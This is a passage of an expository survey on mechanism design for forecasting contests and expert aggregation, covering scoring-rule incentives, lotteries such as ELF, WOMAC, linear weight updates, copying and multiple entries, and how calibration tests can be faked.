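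Adding rivals strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. With one informed player and nine uninformed ones, everyone still reports 0% or 100%. The informed player wins about 16% of the time, and each of the others wins about 9% of the time.

The equilibrium is already more complicated with two events. Suppose the informed player believes each event has a 60% chance and faces one uninformed rival. It reports 50% on both events 37.5% of the time, and otherwise reports 100% on one and 50% on the other. Its reports average about 66%, but it never reports its actual belief of 60%.

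### Why a leader hedges

Monroe and colleagues show that honesty is not the best long-run strategy for every player. Their result contradicts a remark they cite from Aldous, that honesty is best in the long run, and challenges the common view among researchers that these problems fade as the number of questions grows.

Suppose the informed player is 80% confident of one answer on each of ten questions, while its rivals know nothing and report 50%. Each rival scores 7.5 points whatever happens. The informed player's total depends on the number of surprises, meaning questions where the less likely answer is right.

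| Informed player's confidence in each report | Expected total score | Most surprises it can have and still win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 2 | 68% |
| 80% (honest) | 8.4 | 3 | 88% |
| 65% | 8.2 | 4 | 97% |

Reporting 65% lowers the expected score but makes a win more likely. With any number of questions, a player that reports q throughout beats rivals at 50% as long as the share of surprises is below ¾ − q/2. That limit is 35% for an honest report of 80% and 42.5% for a report of 65%. A narrow win is enough, so the informed player can give up part of its expected lead for protection against bad luck.

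Monroe and colleagues generalise this to any number of questions. If all players report close to their beliefs, the informed player can raise its chance of winning by moving its reports halfway from its beliefs to 50%, so there is no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest. The proof requires a large enough gap in knowledge and enough questions. For an informed player with beliefs of 90%, it applies from about 2,300 questions upwards. At 10,000 questions, reporting 70% throughout gives that player a better chance of winning than any set of reports whose typical distance from 90% is at most two percentage points.

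The theorem gives the direction of the incentive, but the incentive can be negligible. In that last example, an honest player loses only if about 30% of the answers are surprises when it expects 10%, which practically never happens over 10,000 questions. Hedging can barely raise its chance of winning, which is already almost 100%. If the player cared even slightly about its score as well as winning, as in Lichtendahl and Winkler's model, it would have a good reason to stay close to its beliefs. Hedging has a larger effect in short contests, such as the one with ten questions.

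Less is known about how uninformed players should forecast in contests with many questions. Monroe and colleagues have not found the equilibrium for such contests. In their numerical experiments, they found no form of exaggeration that helped the uninformed player when the number of questions was large, and they conjecture that none exists in the limit as that number grows.

### When two rivals stay roughly honest

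In the table, both risk and caution made the player who expected to finish level less likely to win. Monroe and colleagues prove a related result for two players who are unsure which of them will win.

In their argument, a player's chance of winning is an S-shaped function of its score on one question, with everything else still uncertain. The middle of this curve is almost straight, so every extra point there adds about the same chance of winning. A player in that part of the curve does best by maximising its expected score, which it can do under a proper rule by reporting honestly. One question can change the gap between the players by at most one point in either direction. If the uncertainty about the other questions is much larger than one point, the curve hardly bends within this range.

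The theorem needs several conditions:

- the standard deviation of the final gap is at least 4 points, whatever the player reports;
- the player believes that it has a fair chance of winning but could not make itself a strong favourite, which keeps its chance between roughly 20% and 80%;
- the gap on each question is uncertain and has a smooth distribution, which makes ties practically impossible.

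Under these conditions, the largest misreport that could be worthwhile on any question is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions.

More questions also make it harder to meet the second condition. If the events have a probability of 70% and the two players' reports are typically 20 percentage points apart, the standard deviation of the final gap reaches 4 points after about 480 questions. But a player that is better by just 0.02 points per question is about 99% likely to be ahead by then, so the players are no longer uncertain who will win. The theorem suits contests that are long enough for luck to add up but too short for small differences in skill to decide the result.

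Monroe and colleagues expect the result to weaken quickly with more than two players. In a group of eleven equally good forecasters, each has only a 9% chance of beating the other ten. Each therefore expects to lose and gains from taking risks. Monroe and colleagues think most real contests are like this, with a group of strong players and many weaker ones. Several winners have admitted to exaggerating, which fits this view.

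### ELF, a lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues looked for an incentive-compatible contest, in which a player who wants to win does best by reporting its belief. They first prove that such a contest must choose the winner partly by chance if honesty is to be strictly better than every other report. Without chance, and with one yes/no question and the rivals' reports fixed, a report can win on a yes, on a no, on both or on neither. There are infinitely many possible beliefs but only these four cases, so many different reports must have the same chance of winning.

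One solution, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), gives better forecasters more chances in a lottery. Suppose players A, B and C report 60%, 50% and 30%, and the event happens.

1. The organiser calculates the quadratic scores, which are 0.84, 0.75 and 0.51.
2. From each score, it subtracts the average score of the other players. For A this gives 0.84 − 0.63 = 0.21, for B 0.075 and for C −0.285.
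3. Each player starts with a chance of 1/3. The organiser adds a third of the difference from the previous step, which brings A to 0.403, B to 0.358 and C to 0.238.
4. The organiser draws the winner with these probabilities.

With n players, the formula for player i's chance is

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others).

The differences always add up to zero, so the chances add up to one. No chance can be negative, because quadratic scores lie between 0 and 1. A player can change only its own score, and its chance of winning rises linearly with that score. The report with the highest expected score therefore also has the highest chance of winning. The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it for payments. It works the same way as the Peer score. Dividing each score by the sum of all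 scores would not work, because that sum depends on the outcome.

Player B shows the difference from the simple contest. Its belief is 50%, and like Alice it has a rival on each side.

| B's report | B's chance in the simple contest | B's chance under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0% | 34.2% |
| 61% | 50% | 33.8% |

ELF also works for players with any attitude to risk, because there is only one prize and both a cautious player and a gambler want the highest chance of winning it. However, ELF needs a score with a fixed minimum and maximum, which rules out the log score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible contest can reliably favour the forecaster with the better expected log score.

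When there are several questions, the organiser can average each player's chances of winning across them and hold one draw. Players still have an incentive to forecast honestly, even if the questions are related. But no player's chance can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 players would win at most 2% of the time, however many questions there were.

A second version, called I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to the player that wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent and the players believe this, honesty is still the best strategy, and the probability that the most accurate player wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a thousand copies of the same question would measure skill no better than one.

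### How many questions does a lottery need?

I-ELF can need a very large number of questions. In March Mania 2017, 442 entrants submitted probabilities for 2,278 pairings, but a 68-team knockout tournament has only 67 games. I-ELF would therefore have awarded only 67 lottery wins, and even a perfect forecaster facing hopeless rivals would have averaged only 0.3 wins.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of questions I-ELF needs grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of players. They propose a different lottery whose requirement grows only with log n. The organiser adds up each player's quadratic scores and then draws the winner, giving each player a probability proportional to

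exp(η × total score).

The number η sets how strongly the lottery favours high scores. If η is 0, everyone has the same chance of winning, and if it is very large, the top scorer almost always wins, as in the simple contest. The lottery uses the multiplicative weights method from machine learning, which can also carry weights from round to round. This method is one of a family called "follow the regularised leader", which favours the players with the highest scores but applies a penalty for concentrating the probability on a few of them.

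With a small η, players report probabilities close to their beliefs. One question changes a player's total by at most one point, and the exponential curve is almost straight over that range. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if η is below ¼, a report that differs from the player's belief by more than 4η is never worth making, whatever the rivals do. With η = 0.0025, no misreport of more than one percentage point is worth making.

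When η is small, the lottery barely distinguishes between players in a short contest. Suppose two players have average scores of 0.84 and 0.80 over 1,000 questions. With η = 0.0025, the better one has only a 52.5% chance of winning. Over 100,000 questions with the same averages, it would win almost certainly.

Frongillo and colleagues give formulas for how many questions are enough to pick a good winner. The table shows the numbers they give for a 95% chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best player's on the quadratic scale.

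| Contest | 100 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contest, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |
| I-ELF | 444,000 | 5,600,000 |

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and an actual contest may need far fewer questions. The growth from left to right is more informative than the individual numbers. With ten times as many players, the number of questions required rises by about a quarter under multiplicative weights, but nearly thirteenfold under I-ELF. A difference of 0.1 is also very large among good forecasters. To get within 0.01, an organiser would need 100 times as many questions in every row.

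Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number of questions an organiser needs by at most a constant factor. That may settle the problem in theory, but the factor is more than 100 in the table, so the problem remains for an organiser with 300 questions.

### WOMAC scores players against their best peers

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to remove the luck instead of adding a lottery. They argue that the problem comes from scoring probabilities against outcomes, which are a noisy measure of forecast quality. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A player that reported 6% gets a quadratic score of 0.12, while one that reported 50% gets 0.75. If the organiser had a good estimate of the true probability, such as 4%, it could score both reports against that estimate instead, giving the first player 0.9996 and the second 0.79.

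WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", builds this estimate from the other players' forecasts. To score one player on one question, the organiser takes these steps:

1. It sets aside the player's own forecasts and the question's outcome.
2. It uses the outcomes of the remaining questions to learn which of the other players are most accurate.
3. It averages those players' forecasts on the question. In the recommended version, this is a plain average of the top few percent.
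4. It measures the squared gap between the player's report and this average.

The player with the smallest total gap wins. WOMAC involves no chance, so the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner.

Two theorems support the idea. The first shows that honesty would be an equilibrium in a contest without a lottery if the organiser could score players against the true probabilities. It assumes, among other things, that the questions are independent and that the players' errors are independent of one another and symmetric around the truth. This result is compatible with the proof by Witkowski and colleagues, who score players against yes/no outcomes and require honesty to be the best strategy whatever the rivals do. The second theorem shows that the best player is more likely to win when the estimate of the truth is less noisy.

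Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two sets of human forecasts. One came from Astral Codex Ten's 2023 prediction contest and covered 50 questions and the 1,683 people who answered all of them. The other came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US intelligence research programme. They kept only its most active questions and forecasters, which left 58 questions and 304 people.

They drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone by WOMAC and by the usual squared error, and checked which score better predicted each person's squared error on ten other questions. They repeated this 150 times for each number of questions. On both datasets, WOMAC scores correlated substantially better with performance on the other questions. An average of roughly the top 5% of forecasters came closest to the actual outcomes, but the exact percentage made little difference, and neither did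 the size of the crowd, from 100 forecasters up to all 1,683.

This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill with fewer questions, but it does not show whether people would forecast honestly under it, because the people in both datasets made their forecasts under other rules. Srinivasan and colleagues say the mechanism's complexity makes its incentives hard to analyse, and they have no proof that players would report their beliefs.

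One reason for doubt is that, as with the proxies in the previous section, a player does best to report the average it expects from its peers, even if it believes something different. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that players are unlikely to end up guessing one another's forecasts, because the organiser selects the peers by their accuracy on real outcomes. Their argument should hold for a player with no special information, for whom the average of the best forecasters is a good estimate of the truth. It is less convincing for a player that knows something the best forecasters have missed, and many organisers want to find such players.

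### Why organisers keep the simple contest

Srinivasan and colleagues know of no important competition that has used ELF or Frongillo and colleagues' method, and they see the lotteries as a major reason. A developer who had the highest score but lost the draw would find the result hard to accept, and a company that hires through a contest wants the same entries to lead to the same choice.

A single large prize also has practical advantages over paying every player according to its score. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix Prize would have attracted so much attention without the chance to win $1,000,000. Making one payment is cheaper than making hundreds, and it can simplify the legal work. Metaculus uses a compromise, sharing the pool in proportion to squared points. This guarantees the top scorer the largest share but still rewards some risk-taking.

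Misreporting may also do less harm when the organiser only wants to find a good forecaster. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that in a long enough contest the best forecaster still wins with high probability in at least one equilibrium, even if nobody reports honestly. However, Aldous's simulations suggest that most real contests may be too short for this.

Other organisers want to use the probabilities, which exaggeration distorts. But Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result, from a model in which players have both shared and private information, that a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Averaging pulls a crowd's forecast too close to 50%, and exaggeration pushes it back. Organisers can make that correction themselves, though, and methods that do so consistently outperform the simple average in practice and can use honest reports.

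Monroe and colleagues suggest two changes for organisers who want to keep the highest-score format or stay close to it. One is to show less on the leaderboard during the contest, because players misreport most when they know they are far ahead or far behind. The other is to drop the low scorers and hold a weighted lottery among the rest. The remaining players would be closer in skill, so the lottery could favour high scores more strongly than Frongillo and colleagues recommend without giving them much reason to exaggerate.

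## Does honesty pay when past scores decide future influence?

An organiser can reward good forecasts with influence instead of money. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, which combined election polls into one prediction. The site weighted pollsters partly by their past performance and published its ratings, so a pollster with a poor rating could lose business.

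In each round, the organiser can combine the systems' reports into a single forecast by weighted average, then raise the weights of the systems that scored well once the outcome is known. A system optimising for influence will choose the report that brings it the most weight, which may differ from the report with the highest expected score.

### A weight that rewards exaggeration

Suppose two systems start with a weight of one half each. After every round, the organiser multiplies each system's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome, then normalises the weights by dividing both by their total. This appears to reward honesty, because before normalisation the logarithm of a system's weight is its total log score plus a constant, and the log score is strictly proper.

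The rival reports 50%. The other system believes 80% and reports q, so its expected next weight is

0.8 · q/(q + 0.5) + 0.2 · (1 − q)/(1.5 − q).

The slope is zero when 0.8/(q + 0.5)² = 0.2/(1.5 − q)². Taking square roots gives q + 0.5 = 2(1.5 − q), so the best report is q = 5/6, or about 83%.

Under the log score, honest reporting maximises the expected logarithm of a system's weight, but this system is maximising its expected weight. Exaggerating raises that only slightly, from 0.5495 to 0.5500, but the distortion grows with confidence. A system whose estimate is 90% does best to report 100%. If it is wrong, its weight falls to zero and stays there, because the organiser updates weights only by multiplying them.

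Switching to the quadratic score does not solve the problem. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the multiplicative weights update, a standard machine-learning method. The update multiplies each weight by 1 − η × (squared error), where η sets how fast the weights respond, and then normalises. In a version of the paper's example, a system believes an event has a 50% chance, two rivals report 0%, all three have equal weight and η is ½. The system's best report is about 53%. If the event happens, both rivals lose half their weight, so a better score adds more to the system's share of the total after a yes than after a no. This distorts reports in the same way as a multiplier that depends on the outcome.

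### An update that is linear in the score

Freeman and colleagues repair this with a different update:

new weight = old weight × (1 + η × (own score − average score)).

The average weights each system's score by its current weight. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and η is at most ½. The gains and losses cancel out, so the weights still add up to one and the organiser doesn't need to normalise them.

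For a system with weight w, the formula multiplies the system's own score by ηw(1 − w), which is positive and already fixed when the system reports. The rest of the formula depends on the rivals, so the report with the highest expected score also gives the system the highest expected weight. The table reworks the two-system example with the quadratic score and η = ½.

| Report, for a belief of 80% | Expected weight, multiplying and normalising | Expected weight, linear update |
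|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5417 | 0.5100 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.5495 | 0.5113 |
| 83.3% | 0.5500 | 0.5111 |
| 90% | 0.5476 | 0.5100 |
| 100% | 0.5333 | 0.5063 |

The formula comes from wagering mechanisms, in which people bet against one another on their forecasts. Lambert and colleagues introduced one in 2008 in which each player puts up a stake and gets back stake × (1 + own score − average score), where the average is weighted by stakes. Total payouts equal total stakes, so the organiser takes no financial risk. No player can lose more than their stake.

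In the repaired update, a system's weight serves as its money. Each system stakes only a fraction η of its weight and keeps the rest, because a system that staked it all could lose nearly everything on one bad forecast and take a long time to recover. This gives the formula above.

The organiser also needs the combined forecast to be accurate. The usual measure is regret, the best single system's total score minus the organiser's. Freeman and colleagues prove that with K systems, T rounds and η = √(ln K / T), expected regret is at most

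2√(T ln K).

With 10 systems and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 96 points, or 0.096 per question. With 100,000 rounds, it is 0.0096 per question.

The proof tracks the weight of the best system, which starts at 1/K and cannot exceed 1. Each round multiplies this weight by 1 + ηd, where d is the system's lead over the average score, so the product of these factors is at most K. Because ln(1 + z) is at least z − z² when z is at least −½, taking logarithms shows that the regret, which is the sum of the leads, is at most (ln K)/η + ηT. The chosen η makes the two terms equal.

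For scores in general, no method can guarantee slower growth than this, even if every system is honest. For the quadratic score, a method called Hedge can keep regret from growing with T, but it does not guarantee honest reports. As of 2020, it was not known whether a method that does guarantee them could match Hedge's regret.

Freeman and colleagues also tested the update on a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football, drawing groups from the 302 people who forecast all 267 games of the 2018–19 season. The linear update did almost exactly as well as the multiplicative one, and Hedge did better than both. Because the forecasts already existed, the test measures how much accuracy the linear update loses, but not how much it gains by making players more honest.

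An organiser may prefer to consult only one system per question, for instance to save on fees. It then never sees how the others would have scored, so it must sometimes choose at random to give every system a chance of being consulted. The regret bound for this version of the update grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that no choice of settings avoids that growth in the worst case.

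### The price of selfish experts

Roughgarden and Schrijvers had earlier studied systems that care about their weight before normalisation. They prove that honesty is the best strategy for such systems exactly when the factor multiplying the weight is a proper score. In the two-system example, the factor is the probability given to the outcome, which is the improper linear score. A system with this goal would report 100% instead of 83%, while a factor based on the quadratic score would make it report honestly. Freeman and colleagues object that influence is relative, since doubling every system's weight would not change the combined forecast.

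The case is harder when an organiser measures its own error by the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which was the main measure in FiveThirtyEight's pollster rankings at the time. If the weights also follow absolute error, every system reports 0% or 100%. Suppose two systems believe 49% and 100%. Their average belief is 74.5%, but they report 0% and 100%, so the organiser sees a tie.

Suppose the organiser must answer yes or no each time. If the systems are honest, the standard method's total error is at most about twice the best system's in the long run. If they are selfish, it can be four times the error of the best system's true beliefs. An update based on the spherical score keeps the systems honest and limits this ratio to 3.41. If the organiser may answer with a probability, the ratio falls to 1 with honest systems, but with selfish ones the best guarantee Roughgarden and Schrijvers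 found is 2.62. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no method of this type can reach a ratio of 1 with selfish systems, however many rounds there are.

Keeping systems honest can increase the organiser's absolute error because the organiser weights systems by one measure and judges itself by another. A system that always reports 50% has the same average absolute error as one that alternates between giving the correct outcome 100% and giving it 0%. A strictly proper score gives the first system more weight, so weights that keep systems honest cannot rank them by absolute error. The organiser can avoid this conflict by measuring its own error with the quadratic score.

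Typical cases may be much milder than the worst ones. In a simulation with ten systems and 10,000 rounds, the updates based on proper scores ended with about 2% more error than the best system. The standard update, with systems exaggerating as the theory predicts, ended with 15% to 20% more.

### Planning several rounds ahead

Under the linear update, honest reporting maximizes a system's expected next weight. But a system can sometimes raise its expected weight in later rounds by misreporting, as Freeman and colleagues show with two systems of equal weight. The first system's true estimates are 70% in the first round and 60% in the second, while its rival reports 40% and then 0%. With η = ½, the first system maximizes its expected weight after both rounds by reporting about 69.4% in the first round instead of 70%.

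It understates its belief slightly because it expects to beat its rival in the second round, and a good score adds the most weight when its weight w is one half, where w(1 − w) is largest. Understating keeps its weight closer to one half. The gain is about 0.000004, and as of 2020 nobody had established whether larger gains were possible.

Frongillo and colleagues show that exponential weights, a standard method, work nearly as well against systems that plan ahead. The previous section used these weights to draw one winner, but here they choose a system to follow in every round. Misreporting by more than 4η is still never worthwhile, whichever future rounds a system cares about, and regret relative to the systems' real beliefs grows with √T. The result assumes that each system's beliefs are fixed, so that no system learns from its rivals' reports.

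The first method to make exact honesty the best strategy for such systems, while regret per round still shrinks to zero, came from Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*. It adapts I-ELF, the contest with a separate lottery for each question:

1. For every past question, the organiser draws one system at random.
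2. That system receives a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × (1 − its score on the question).
3. The system with the fewest penalty points supplies the next forecast, and chance breaks ties.
4. After the next outcome, the organiser discards all the points and draws them again.

A report on a question can change only the system's own chance of a penalty on that question, and a penalty never helps the system. The system should therefore minimize that chance on every question, whichever future round it is optimizing for. Under a proper score, it does this by reporting its belief.

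Regret grows faster under the exactly honest method, in proportion to √(TK) log T, compared with √(T ln K) for the linear update. With 100 systems, √K is 10 and √(ln K) is about 2. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly honest method can avoid the factor √K, but have not proved it. The linear update is probably the better choice for most organisers. Freeman and colleagues preferred it to a similar lottery even for systems that plan ahead, because it gave them so little incentive to misreport and the lottery did worse on the football data.

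The proof by Komiyama and colleagues also assumes each system believes that the outcomes and its rivals' reports are independent from one round to the next. That assumption fails if rivals learn from a system's reports.

### Waiting and bluffing

When reports are public, an honest report can help a rival. Whether a system should hold back information depends on how its information relates to the rival's. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) analyse this in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, using a market maker, a program that holds one current forecast that players take turns changing. A player that moves the forecast from r to q earns the log score of q minus the log score of r, so honesty is best for a player with only one turn.

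Suppose A moves first, then B, then A again. The table gives A's expected earnings in two examples, assuming that B is honest and learns nothing from A's silence.

| What A and B know | A reports honestly at once | A waits for B |
|---|---|---|
| The event is that two coins both land heads, and each player sees one coin | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| The event has a 50% chance, and each player has a separate clue that is right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.13 |

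In the coin example, the forecast starts at 25%. If A reports honestly on its first turn, B can work out A's coin and move the forecast to 0% or 100%, leaving A nothing to earn on its second turn. If A waits, B's report reveals B's coin, and A makes the final correction. Waiting helps A because each coin is worth more once the other is known. In the example with two clues, A should report before B does, because the clues overlap and each is worth less once the other is public.

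Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium when the players' clues are independent given the outcome, as in the second row. When the clues are simply independent of each other, like the coins, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. A player may wait, or bluff by moving the forecast the wrong way and correcting it later at a profit. If the game has no fixed end, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite time. Their remedy is to shrink the earnings from later moves, which discourages waiting.

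These results assume that players maximise expected earnings and know how each other's information is structured. Two AI systems that read the same news may share both clues and mistakes, which fits neither condition. An organiser can prevent waiting and bluffing within a round by sealing all reports until submissions close, but rivals can still learn from reports from earlier rounds.

### Copying the crowd

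A system that can see the other reports may not need any information of its own to beat their average score. Suppose three systems have equal weight. One reports 90%, another reports 50%, and the third copies their average, 70%. If the event happens, the rivals' quadratic scores average 0.87 and the copier scores 0.91. If it doesn't, they average 0.47 and the copier scores 0.51. The copier is ahead by 0.04 either way, because the quadratic score of an average report is never below the average of the scores.

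Under the linear update, the copier's weight therefore rises whenever the others disagree. If this example repeated for 100 rounds with η = ½, and the rivals' weights stayed equal to each other, the copier's weight would grow from 33% to about 79%. The copier's forecasts are accurate, so the organiser's scores may not get worse at first. But the systems that did the research lose most of their influence, and with it their reason to keep doing research.

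Metaculus hides its crowd forecast at the start of many questions to limit copying, and it can give this Hidden Period more weight by setting the share of a question's coverage that players can earn during it. Coverage measures how much of the question's lifetime a player had an active forecast. If the share is 50%, a player that waits for the reveal can reach at most 50% coverage, even if the Hidden Period was short. Under the tournament rule Metaculus used before March 2024, halving a player's coverage halved its claim on the prize pool.

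If only forecasts made while the crowd forecast is hidden are scored, a system gains nothing by copying the crowd after the reveal, but it also gains nothing by updating its forecast when later news arrives. An organiser that needs fresh forecasts can run several sealed rounds on the same question. Hiding the crowd forecast doesn't stop a system from copying another forecast of the same event, such as a market price.

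### Several entries and new identities

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that letting an owner enter more than one system does not by itself reward false reports. An owner who wants the largest total weight for a group of systems before normalisation should still have each one report its belief. The same holds for the group's next total weight under the linear update, because that total rises linearly with each system's score.

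The incentive changes if the owner benefits only from its best entry, perhaps by advertising that entry's record. Suppose 100 questions each have a 70% chance of yes, and an honest system reports 70% on all of them. Another owner enters 20 systems, each of which tosses a coin on every question to choose between reporting 60% and 80%. Each entry loses 1 point on average from these errors, while luck moves its total by about 0.9 points relative to the honest system's. A single entry beats the honest system about 14% of the time, but the best of the 20 beats it about 95% of the time, with an average lead of 0.7 points. Over the next 100 questions, the winning entry should score 1 point less than the honest system on average.

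An organiser can guard against this by asking owners to name their main entry in advance, or by testing the chosen entry on new questions. The organiser should also divide starting weight among owners instead of entries. Otherwise, an owner with nine rivals could raise its starting weight from 10% to 53% by entering ten identical systems.

Owners can also escape a poor record by registering a system under a new name. With η = 0.05, the weight of a system that trails the average score by 0.05 on every question falls from 10% to 2.9% in 500 rounds. If newcomers start at 10%, a new name restores the lost weight. The option to start again also rewards exaggeration from the beginning. If a new system faces a rival at 50% and can replace its identity without penalty after a wrong answer, it should report 100% even when it believes the probability is 80%.

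The organiser can check identities, charge for entry or give newcomers very little weight. A low starting weight is unfair to honest newcomers, who need many rounds to gain influence, but the organiser's regret bound grows slowly as that weight falls, because a starting weight of w replaces ln K with ln(1/w) in the proof. Starting the best system at 0.1% instead of 10%, with η adjusted to match, raises the bound over 1,000 rounds from 96 points to 166.

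## Can calibration be tested over many rounds without being faked?

An organiser with only one forecaster can't compare it with others, but can check its calibration over many rounds. Forecasters can game this check. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities can sometimes improve its record by misreporting them, and one that knows nothing can pass.

The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The organiser groups the rounds by report, as in the split of the quadratic score, but averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones. If the report q occurs n times in T rounds and the event happens in a share f of those n rounds, then

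ECE = the sum, over all reports q, of (n/T) × |f − q|.

ECE is an error, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

### False reports that improve the record

A forecaster reports a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and 55 land heads. It must then forecast ten more tosses that it knows will land tails.

| Report on the ten certain tails | Rounds at 50% | Heads in those rounds | ECE | Total log score |
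|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 100 | 55 | 0.045 | −69.3 |
| 50% | 110 | 55 | 0 | −76.2 |

The honest forecaster made no mistake, since the number of heads in 100 fair tosses typically differs from 50 by about four. The ten false reports hide this bad luck by adding ten tails to the group with too many heads. Together they worsen the log score by ten times ln 2, or 6.9 points.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence in which a forecaster can fake calibration indefinitely. Each block of three rounds has a fair coin toss, a certain no and a certain yes. The forecaster reports 50% on the toss. If the toss gives a yes, it also reports 50% on the certain no; otherwise, it reports 50% on the certain yes. Exactly half the events it rates at 50% then happen, so its ECE is zero.

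Certain events make calibration easy to fake, but a forecaster can also fake it without them. Haghtalab and colleagues prove this for smooth calibration error, a variant of ECE that treats nearby reports as similar. For any sequence of T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0% and 100%, an honest forecaster's total error grows with √T. A dishonest strategy can keep the total error to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

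ECE can reward false reports even if the forecaster submits all of them before seeing any outcome. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events with true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster never repeats a report, so every group contains a single event, and the expected ECE is about 0.48. With 1,000 events, a forecaster that always reports 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.013.

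Organisers usually reduce this problem by sorting reports into bins, such as 60% to 70%. But an honest forecaster that uses all the bins still has fewer events in each, and so more noise, than a forecaster that puts every report in one bin. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with m bins the honest forecaster's error is larger by a factor of roughly √m, or about three with ten bins.

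### Passing without any knowledge

Some tests are so weak that a forecaster can pass them with a simple rule. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider a test that compares only the average report with the share of events that happen. The forecaster can pass by keeping a running total of its reports minus the outcomes. It reports 100% when the total is negative, 0% when it is positive and 50% when it is zero.

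After the first round, this forecaster repeats the previous outcome with complete certainty. Its running total stays within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 rounds its average report is within half a percentage point of the true share. On fair coin tosses it would be wrong about half the time and average a quadratic score of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for always reporting 50%.

A low ECE is harder to fake because ECE compares each reported probability separately with how often the event happened when that probability was reported. Suppose an adversary sees each report before choosing the outcome, and makes the event happen only if the report is below 50%. Every reported probability is then off by at least 50 percentage points, so no forecaster can keep its ECE below 0.5.

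Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can stay calibrated against an adversary by randomising its reports. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except its random draws. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between reporting 49% and 51%, the adversary can no longer choose the outcome based on the report. If the adversary makes the event happen half the time, the event's frequency ends up close to 50% for both reports. If it favours one outcome, the forecaster can move its reports in that direction.

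Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a suitable strategy exists:

1. Fix the number of rounds and allow only the reports 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The adversary chooses a sequence of outcomes. The forecaster chooses a rule that turns each possible history into a report, and it loses an amount equal to its calibration error.
2. Suppose the adversary had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could calculate the probability of the next event and report it, rounded to the nearest allowed value. With enough rounds, its calibration error would be small.
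3. The minimax theorem of game theory states that, in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player that may randomise does as well by moving first as by moving second. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that keeps its expected error small against every sequence.

The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the events. The proof does not give a practical way to find it, since with ten rounds and 11 allowed reports there are 11^1023 rules to choose from. But the 1998 paper also gives an algorithm whose average ECE after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3). At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many rounds, while an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses needs four times as many. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) reports that later work slightly improved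 the rate, and that no method can guarantee a rate faster than about T^(−0.46).

### Stricter tests have the same weakness

An organiser can look for patterns that ECE misses. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and a forecaster reports a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecaster's ECE is close to zero, even if the organiser checks odd and even days separately. But if the organiser checks only the days that follow two dry ones, it rained on all of them.

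Adding such checks does not prevent faking if the forecaster knows what they are. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that covers any list of checks, even an infinite one, as long as the checks can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. By the theorem, a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can eventually satisfy all of them, whatever the weather does.

In 2003, Sandroni proved a more general result that is not limited to calibration tests. It applies to any test that ends by a fixed round and gives a forecaster that reports the true probabilities at least, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever process generates the events. For any such test, a forecaster that knows nothing about the process has a strategy with at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes.

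The proof uses the same kind of game, which the forecaster wins if it passes the test. Suppose the adversary announces that it will choose at random among several processes. This random choice defines a single process that gives each event a definite probability, so the forecaster can report those probabilities and pass the test, just as an honest expert would. A version of the minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can pass even without the announcement.

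Keeping the test secret may not prevent faking. Foster and Vohra argue that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among tests that honest experts pass, and such a choice is itself a test that honest experts pass.

Olszewski and Sandroni consider tests with no deadline that use only the outcomes so far and the reports the forecaster has actually made. If an honest expert passes such a test with a probability of at least 95%, a forecaster that knows nothing can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as it likes. Collecting more data therefore doesn't prevent faking.

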